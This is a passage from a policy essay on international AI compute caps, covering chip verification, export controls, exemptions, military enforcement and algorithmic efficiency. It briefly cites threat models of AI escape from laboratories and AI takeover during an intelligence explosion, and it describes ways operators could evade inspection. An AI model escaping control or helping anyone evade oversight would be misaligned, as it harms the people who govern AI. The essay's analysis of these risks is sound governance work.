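| 10^27 FLOP | 79% | 2 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.08% | About 3,800 |

The check would be harder in practice. An operator could divide an illegal run among several sites, so inspectors would have to add up the unexplained hours across a whole country. A careful inspector would also allow for the chips having run at more than 40% of their peak.

The two sides would also need somewhere to do the reruns. Neither American nor Chinese companies would want to send their code to a computer run by the other country's government. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests neutral data centres that the parties would build and guard together. Scher and Thiergart call a facility that both sides trust "a tall order" and think its development would have to start early.

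A simpler option is to restrict the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. A group could still answer users' questions, because sending text takes little data, but it could not easily join a large training run, in which groups have to exchange updates to the model's weights. For a model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each, a full exchange of 200 gigabytes would take nearly half an hour over a connection of one gigabit per second. A group training alone at 40% utilisation would need more than 600 years to reach Aguirre's limit, but only about seven and a half months to reach MIRI's.

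The United States and China would both have to examine any device that enforced the limit on compute. If the United States supplied a sealed network monitor, China could suspect that it was built to spy or to hide American violations. The UN board recommends joint audits of hardware and software to rule out back doors. The devices could include power meters that detect tampering, although these can't show what a chip is calculating.

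| Method | Usable now? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and other intelligence | Yes | Reliable detection of small or disguised sites |
| Inspectors who count chips | Yes | Permission to enter |
| Access to company records | Yes | Protection for trade secrets |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Soon, with minor changes to existing technology | Devices both sides have examined, and protection against better distributed training |
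| Rerunning declared work | Not between rivals | A data centre both sides trust |
| Checks inside the chips | No | Protection against tampering by a government |

Experts disagree sharply about the last row. The UN board reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossibility. If the two governments wanted a cap soon, they would have to rely on the methods in the first three rows. Those methods could probably verify a high limit, but they could not give much assurance about a limit as low as MIRI's.

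Military and intelligence data centres would be the hardest to inspect. MIRI's draft allows more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive sites. A rival would most expect to find a secret project at these sites, so a broad exception for them could ruin the agreement. As a fallback, the draft requires the owner to switch off any group of chips whose use the technical body cannot verify. An army might accept that for a spare cluster but would probably refuse for one it used every day.

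Chinese and Western researchers have begun to study these problems together. In November, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) drew on past cooperation to examine what the two countries could and could not verify. It argues that verification could help them cooperate on a wider range of risks.

### Bringing in other countries

An agreement between two governments would leave almost 200 others free to host training runs. The main incentive MIRI proposes for them to join is access to chips. Members could buy AI chips from one another and use them under supervision, but normally could not sell them to non-members. Chipmaking equipment would be harder to get even for members, because a country could join, build factories and then leave. Each transfer of equipment would need the approval of both the United States and China.

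The draft's export restrictions cover far more than AI chips. Members would need the technical body's permission to sell a non-member any chip made with a 28-nanometre or more advanced process. The industry introduced that process around 2011, and phones, cars and ordinary computers all contain such chips. The body could approve these sales routinely, but its power to refuse them would put enormous pressure on a small non-member country. Aguirre's plan would restrict only high-end hardware and offers members technical help in managing their AI systems.

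MIRI's draft agreement would allow non-members to rent computing power in member countries, because inspectors would be monitoring those chips. This seems wise because it would let a hospital in a non-member country keep using AI and would reduce that country's reasons to build its own supply. If members needed more pressure later, they could withdraw this access or add trade sanctions, restrictions on assets and visa bans.

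Earlier treaties offer some evidence in favor of trade pressure. Scholefield and colleagues cite research that found treaties more effective when they concerned trade or finance and included a means of enforcement. They also describe a proposal to certify countries that meet AI safety standards. To keep its certificate, a country would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries, so staying out would cost more as more countries joined.

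Denying chip exports works slowly against a country that already has enough chips, and sanctions may not work at all against a determined government. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite UN sanctions.

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China claims it as its own territory and would object to Taiwan signing as a state. MIRI suggests copying Taiwan's position on nuclear weapons. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits international inspectors under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

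### The Montreal Protocol's trade limits

The best-known environmental treaty to use trade in this way is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its members had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members by 1990 and stop exporting to them by 1993. Every country eventually joined.

Trade restrictions were one reason countries joined the Montreal Protocol, and help for poorer countries was another. In 1990 the members created a fund to help these countries pay to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals, and China and India joined over the next two years. Poorer countries also had ten extra years to meet the targets. A compute agreement could similarly offer cheap access to supervised data centres. There is no obvious equivalent of the extra time, because a country that could exceed the cap for ten years would attract developers from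 everywhere else.

The comparison is also weak because large training runs have no comparable substitute. Companies could replace the banned chemicals with others that did much the same job, so countries could join the protocol without giving up refrigerators. A compute limit would require countries to give up something they might want very much, and some might accept the loss of trade instead.

An agreement on compute could still borrow two rules from the protocol. The first let members trade with a non-member that had shown it was following the rules, which would suit Taiwan. The second delayed the protocol's entry into force until at least 11 countries that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's use of the chemicals had ratified it. A version based on compute would need changing, because the United States alone hosts more than two-thirds of the AI compute added since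 2022. The agreement would have to state that both the United States and China must ratify it.

### Whether to exempt an international laboratory

Some proposals would let a joint laboratory train larger models than anyone else is allowed to. Miotti and his co-author Akash Wasil have separately called for a "Multinational AGI Consortium". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. The activist Tolga Bilge proposed a Joint AI Safety Laboratory that could use up to 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the ordinary limit of 10^23. Scholefield and colleagues reject any such exemption in their treaty.

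The case for a shared laboratory is that somebody has to find out how to control powerful AI, and it could do this without a race. It might also attract skilled researchers to the organisation that oversees the cap, and give smaller countries a part in work that a few companies now dominate.

The main objection to exempting an international laboratory from the limit is that international ownership does not make a model controllable. A model above the limit that could escape from OpenAI could also escape from an international laboratory. If models just above the limit are safe, every government will want an exemption for its own important projects. A rule without exceptions is also easier to defend in public and to verify.

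Supporters can reply that a cautious limit has a safety margin, so some models above it would be safe for a careful laboratory but too risky for dozens of competing companies. This argument is reasonable for a limit as low as MIRI's but weaker for Aguirre's, which allows models much larger than GPT-4 and so leaves less room between the limit and danger. As a compromise, MIRI's technical body could authorise specific larger runs, for example for medical technology or safety tests, unless the United States or China objected.

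A joint laboratory would also need its own security, budget and rules on who could use its models, and governments could argue over these for years. They could agree on a cap first and negotiate the laboratory later. Miotti's draft allows for this, because its future agency would study powerful systems and could lift the limit once it had compelling evidence that they were safe.

### Countries without a vote

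Under MIRI's draft, only the United States and China would have a vote at first. They could change the limit and amend the agreement without asking any other member. The other members could send the council recommendations, which it could ignore, and attend a review conference every three years.

This would be hard for many governments to accept. Countries such as India, France and Brazil would have to declare their chips and open their data centres to inspectors under rules that two foreign powers could rewrite at any time. To leave, a country would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its larger AI clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. For South Korea, that could mean losing the factories of Samsung and SK Hynix.

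Scher and colleagues reply that AI changes quickly and that an agreement with fewer decision-makers can adapt faster. The two council members would pay the regular budget and could admit other countries with particular power or influence over AI. The cap would also apply to the two council members, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons. Countries would still not be fully equal, because companies could keep running the 50 to 100 models that had already exceeded 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. But many of those models have published weights, so other countries could use them.

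A larger council would be fairer but slower to act. Miotti's draft invites every member to a yearly conference on the limit but sets no voting rule, so one country might be able to block a change that most thought urgent. A reasonable compromise would let the United States and China tighten the limit temporarily in an emergency, as MIRI proposes, but require a majority of the other members to approve permanent changes. The supplier states have a particularly good claim to a seat, because the agreement could not deny chips to anyone without their cooperation.

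### Sabotage and military force

Under MIRI's draft, any member with credible evidence that a country or company was trying to build superintelligence could take "Protective Actions" against it. These include cyberattacks, seizing chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. The member taking action would have to explain it publicly, limit harm to civilians and stop once the threat was gone. It could not use the action to take territory or overthrow a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

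The draft treats anyone who exceeds its limits without authorisation as trying to build superintelligence. A secret training run a tenth the size of GPT-4's could therefore be grounds for an attack, if milder measures had failed and force was necessary and proportionate. A member could act without the council's prior approval, and the council could criticise it afterwards only if the United States and China both agreed.

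Scher and colleagues argue that governments would act this way in any case if they believed superintelligence threatened their survival. They point to the cyberattack that destroyed Iranian centrifuges around 2010 and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. They conclude that clear rules would make violations less tempting and abuse less likely.

There are good reasons to doubt this part of the draft. The UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and many lawyers would not count a training run as an armed attack. Evidence about what chips are doing is often ambiguous, so a country could attack a site that was following the rules. The precedents involve a country without nuclear weapons, but neither the United States nor China could bomb the other's data centres without risking nuclear war. The threat of force would therefore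 fall mainly on weaker countries, most of which would also have no vote.

Milder responses would be more believable between the two largest powers. If one side refused an inspection, the other could suspend chip sales, cut off rented computing or lift its own limit. If the chips needed licences from both governments, either could let the licences expire. MIRI also mentions discouraging withdrawal by keeping important AI hardware in third countries, where others could confiscate or destroy it if a member left. A cap needs some response to cheating, but governments could agree on these measures and leave out military force.

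An effective agreement needs at least two governments, the United States and China, which would have to admit each other's inspectors. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would have to apply the same export rules, whether or not they took part in the negotiations, so that members could deny chips to countries that stayed out. No company would have to sign, but the operators of the largest data centres in both countries, including Google, Microsoft and Huawei, would have to open their sites and records.

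## Keeping the limit effective as AI needs less compute

A limit of 10^27 FLOP would become weaker every year even if every government enforced it. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so a model that takes more than 10^27 FLOP to train today would eventually take less and become legal to build. Governments could lower the limit, but they would then have to catch violations that involved fewer and fewer chips.

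### Why a fixed limit weakens

AI needs less compute over time mainly because algorithms improve. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 10^27 FLOP today, and the limit is set just below that. If a new training method halves the compute needed, a company can legally build an equally dangerous model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

Cheaper chips let more organisations afford the same amount of computation. Aguirre's Keep the Future Human cites a study which found that the cost of a given level of computing performance fell by about 30% a year. Aguirre concedes that as chips get faster, his rules would apply to smaller and smaller clusters, and perhaps eventually to single chips. A regulator would then have to deal with many more owners.

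Training across distant sites would make the limit harder to enforce. If developers learned to train models over slower connections between chips, they could divide 320,000 chips among 32 sites of 10,000 each. The training run would still be illegal, but inspectors would have to find the sites and prove that they were working together.

Developers can also spend more computation on running a finished model. Aguirre's speed limit restricts this, but efficiency gains would weaken that limit too. GPT-4 needed about 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s to run at the pace of human thought, so a limit of 10^20 FLOP/s would let one system run 25,000 copies at once. If an equally capable model needed a sixth of the computation per token, the same limit would allow 150,000 copies.

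### How fast the requirement is falling

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that the training compute needed for a given ability falls about sixfold each year. They first combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of ability. They then described a model's position on that scale as

C = k ln F + b

where C is the model's ability, F is its training compute, k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they compared models within three families of Meta's Llama models, since each family shares the same methods and data but includes models of different sizes. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models of each period, b rose by about 0.297 a year. A developer that wanted to keep C constant could therefore divide its compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, every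 year.

The estimate is very uncertain, mainly because the Llama families gave different values of k. The plausible range runs from no improvement to a fiftyfold reduction each year. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models, their central estimate rose to ninefold. Aguirre cites an older study of image recognition that found a rate of only 2.5-fold, and he wrote that even at that rate a computation limit "would not be a useful one for very long".

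Newer evidence suggests that progress has sped up since Ho and colleagues collected their data. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models, which measures how badly a model predicts text before later stages of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Larger training runs also reduce the loss, and improvement on broader measures of ability has not sped up as much, so efficiency may not be improving seven times faster.

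AI systems may be causing some of the acceleration by helping with research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an independent evaluator with access to internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, and attributed most of the change to help from AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check these findings properly. Still, sixfold a year now looks more likely to be too low than too high.

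### What Anthropic's figures mean for a cap of 10^27

On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). This is the clearest sign yet that a limit of 10^27 operations may be too high.

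Aguirre's cap would have allowed all of those models, and it would allow successors that use ten times as much compute. In Ho and colleagues' formula, ten times the compute adds 0.168 × ln 10, or about 0.39, to a model's ability. The most capable models were improving by about 0.55 a year, so the tenfold increase would allow around eight months of progress, even without better algorithms.

According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's post, he also thinks a developer could remain among the leaders without any training run above 10^26 FLOP, even if it put no limits on its own research. If he is right, a cap of 10^27 FLOP might never restrict the best developers.

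There are two reasons for caution. Aguirre's counting method could give higher totals for the same models, because it includes the computation used to produce AI-generated training data. Kaplan also wrote "most", so the strongest models may have used more. One commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, guessed that Anthropic's next large run would take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. A run of that size would break the cap.

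California's and New York's AI safety laws use 10^26 FLOP to decide which models count as frontier models. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said using this threshold alone could miss capable models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10^25 for large developers, although it expects the lower threshold to affect its own models more than most competitors'. By contrast, the advice to the European Commission was to raise its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26.

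### The same ability with fewer chips

A 90-day training run of 10^27 FLOP needs about 320,000 H100s at 40% utilisation. The next table shows what training an equally capable model would need if the compute required fell sixfold a year. The costs assume an initial price of about $31,000 per H100, falling by 30% a year.

| Years from now | Training compute | H100s for a 90-day run | Cost of the chips | Most such clusters outside the US and China |
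|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^27 FLOP | 320,000 | $10 billion | 11 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP | 54,000 | $1.2 billion | 67 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 8,900 | $140 million | 400 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP | 1,500 | $16 million | 2,400 |

The last column divides the roughly 3.6 million H100-equivalents outside the United States and China at the end of 2025 by the size of each cluster. The real numbers would be much lower at first, because the owners use most of these chips for other work. But the stock is growing quickly, so the figures for later years could be too low.

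At the start, only the largest technology companies and a few governments could afford such a run. After one year, Huawei's Horinger site could do it by itself using two-thirds of its chips. After two years, the run would need fewer than 10,000 chips, the smallest cluster that satellites can reliably find. There would also be enough chips outside the two largest powers to build two such clusters in every country. After three years, a medium-sized company or a well-funded criminal group could buy the hardware.

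The result depends heavily on the rate:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | H100s after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time until fewer than 10,000 are enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 130,000 | 51,000 | 21,000 | 3 years 9 months |
| 6-fold | 54,000 | 8,900 | 1,500 | 1 year 11 months |
| 9-fold | 36,000 | 4,000 | 440 | 1 year 7 months |
| 20-fold | 16,000 | 800 | 40 | 1 year 2 months |

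These times apply only to a developer that knows the best methods. OpenAI and Anthropic keep most of theirs secret, so a company in a small country could be a year or more behind them. This secrecy helps keep a compute cap effective, but much of that benefit could quickly disappear if an algorithm were stolen or published.

### Lowering the limit on a schedule

Governments could lower the limit as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold each year, keeping that ability out of reach would mean cutting a limit of 10^27 FLOP to 1.7 × 10^26 after one year and 4.6 × 10^24 after three. At three years, the limit would be less than half the compute used to train GPT-4, and it would reach MIRI's figure of 10^24 just under four years after the start.

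Nobody knows the rate well enough to write the schedule in advance. If the treaty assumed sixfold a year and the true figure was 2.5-fold, the limit would be almost six times stricter than necessary after two years, and companies could fairly complain. If the true figure was ninefold, the limit would be more than twice as loose as intended after the same period.

A schedule could still be better than negotiating each reduction separately. If every cut required the consent of both the United States and China, either could keep the old limit by doing nothing. The agreement could lower the limit automatically each year unless both governments voted to delay the cut. It would also need a way to correct the rate of reduction, perhaps by having a technical body repeat Ho and colleagues' calculation with new models.

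The two governments could agree on a schedule by themselves, but enforcing it would involve more countries every year. Within about four years, a cap that began at Aguirre's level would need the kind of inspections MIRI proposes. Even those would eventually fall short. If the compute needed fell sixfold a year, the 90-day run would fit on 16 H100s, the smallest cluster MIRI would register, after about five and a half years.

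Another option is to limit what a model can do. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross each limit until they could better understand and monitor their models. A better algorithm would not loosen such a limit, because the limit applies to the result of training, not the compute used.

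Kaplan's main objection is that pretraining loss misses the improvement from reinforcement learning, a later stage that trains a model by rewarding successful answers. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.5 on Anthropic's index of ability. A limit on loss alone could also push developers towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be less safe. Larsen, Lifland and Westover add in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026) that developers could game the measure. They think such a limit would help, but less than other ways of slowing progress.

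The practical problem for rival governments is that inspectors would need access to a model to test its loss or ability, whereas they can count chips without seeing the model. Chip companies could not do this testing for them.

### Restricting research

Governments could instead try to slow algorithmic progress, as MIRI's draft does. The case for this has become stronger as training runs have become more efficient. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns that if governments delay only the training runs, developers will build up a "software overhang" of unused improvements. Other countries could steal these improvements during the delay, and AI capabilities could jump when the runs resumed.

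A research ban needs cooperation from more countries than any other response, because one published paper can help developers everywhere. The United States and China could restrict their leading companies, but universities and start-ups in Britain, France, Canada and many other countries also employ people who could find better methods. Their governments would have to limit what researchers could study or publish, and might resist this more strongly than inspections of data centres.

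Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and testing them at the scale of the leading companies takes a lot of chips. Governments could therefore slow research by limiting the compute it uses, without deciding which papers people may write.

### Limiting the share of compute spent on research

The AI Futures Project has the most developed plan for this. Under the proposal by Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, AI companies would regularly disclose how they use their compute, and outside auditors would check the figures. The process has four steps:

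1. The company logs every job on its chips, including who ran it, which chips it used and for how long.
2. People and AI systems classify each job by whether it helps to make models more capable. The company converts different chips into a common unit and estimates how much of its hardware was idle.
3. The company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of a random sample of projects that it classified as unrelated to capabilities.
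4. An independent auditor verifies the disclosure.

Capabilities research here means more than training the next model. It includes experiments with algorithms, the production of training data, and the use of AI agents for either. The proposal gives invented examples of a disclosure before and after a limit:

| Use of compute | Without a limit | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research, including customer data reused for training | 66% | 20% |
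| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Monitoring for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Larsen and Dean estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would add about a year before an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems improve AI too quickly for people to keep up. They call that year "most likely insufficient to prevent AI takeover" and want governments to use it to put a more durable policy in place, such as MIRI's agreement. They say they published quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail.

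The plan's weaknesses are mostly about verification. Dean and Larsen acknowledge on the proposal's website that the basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. A company could label capabilities work as safety research, or pass the work to another company with its own chips. Executives could lie, and employees could hide projects from them.

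Dean and Larsen think extra auditing measures could reduce the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of a company's compute, a company that reported spending 15% could actually be spending 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allowed. Overspending by that much would shorten the delay but probably not eliminate it.

A limit on the share of compute used for capabilities research also lets that research grow as the company gets more compute. Cutting the share from 66% to 15% reduces the research by a factor of 4.4. If the company's stock of chips tripled every year, as the world's did in 2025, its research would be using as much compute as before the cut in about 16 months. A longer delay would require lowering the percentage every year or limiting the total instead of the share.

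Some of the necessary reporting has already begun. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute, and the company plans to let outside evaluators work inside it to verify such figures. OpenAI has also committed to embedded evaluators, according to 机器之心. Both companies' measures are voluntary, and neither has accepted a 15% cap.

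A single government can require disclosures from its own developers, and an American state may do so first. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a bill introduced in California on December 8 that would cap the share of compute that the largest developers spend on research into frontier models. The bill does not yet name a percentage. The cap would start in April 2027, but developers would not need independent verification of their reports until October 2028.

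Algorithmic progress could also undermine the cap in the California bill. The bill exempts models trained with no more than 10^25 FLOP, so a company might avoid the cap by doing its research with smaller models. If the compute needed to match a given model falls sixfold a year, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need less than 10^25 in about 15 months. Lifland and his co-authors, who advised one of the bill's sponsors, want lawmakers to remove or revise the exemption.

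The bill would combine the cap with a waiting period before a developer could use a new model for frontier research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) favours using both if politically feasible. The cap slows research immediately, while the waiting period has more effect later, when AI systems do most of the research.

An international version would be much harder to verify than a limit on total FLOP. Chips can count operations, but the count doesn't show whether an experiment is meant to make a model more capable or safer. Auditors would need the companies' job logs and perhaps their code and data, which American companies would strongly resist showing to a Chinese auditor. Chip suppliers could help show that a company had declared all its hardware, but the main task would be establishing what its experiments were for, which suppliers could not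 do. This response therefore fits badly with Aguirre's idea of verification by a handful of hardware companies.

### Why a cap could still buy time

Compute still matters a great deal, even though each model needs less of it. Kaplan himself calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, artificial training data and reinforcement learning. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that compute will matter more as AI systems take over research, because a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and experiments at once. On this view, America's compute advantage over China, about nine to one, is worth more than a lead of a few months in research.

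This argument supports limits on research compute more than it supports Aguirre's cap. His cap applies to each model, so a company with a million chips could run thousands of small experiments without exceeding it. The improvements from those experiments would let the company build a better model under the same cap.

However, a cap on each model would still slow progress once developers reached it. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithms alone would raise ability by about 0.3 units a year if training compute stayed constant, compared with 0.55 when compute was growing too. By that estimate, a binding cap would cut the pace by almost half. Their range for algorithms alone is 0.1 to 0.5 units, so the reduction could be anywhere from about a tenth to four-fifths. Aguirre accepts that caps will become harder to maintain and may become less relevant, but thinks the extra time they provide is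 valuable.

A cap of 10^27 would gain less time than he expected in 2025, because many leading models are now well below it. A cap near 10^26 would slow developers sooner. It would also give governments more reason to agree on the rules for lowering the cap before signing, since they would have less time to do so afterwards.

To keep the limit effective for the first year or two, at least the United States and China would have to lower it together and audit how their leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, use compute. The developers would have to open their records. If the compute AI needs keeps falling sixfold a year, nearly every country with a data centre would have to help within about three years.
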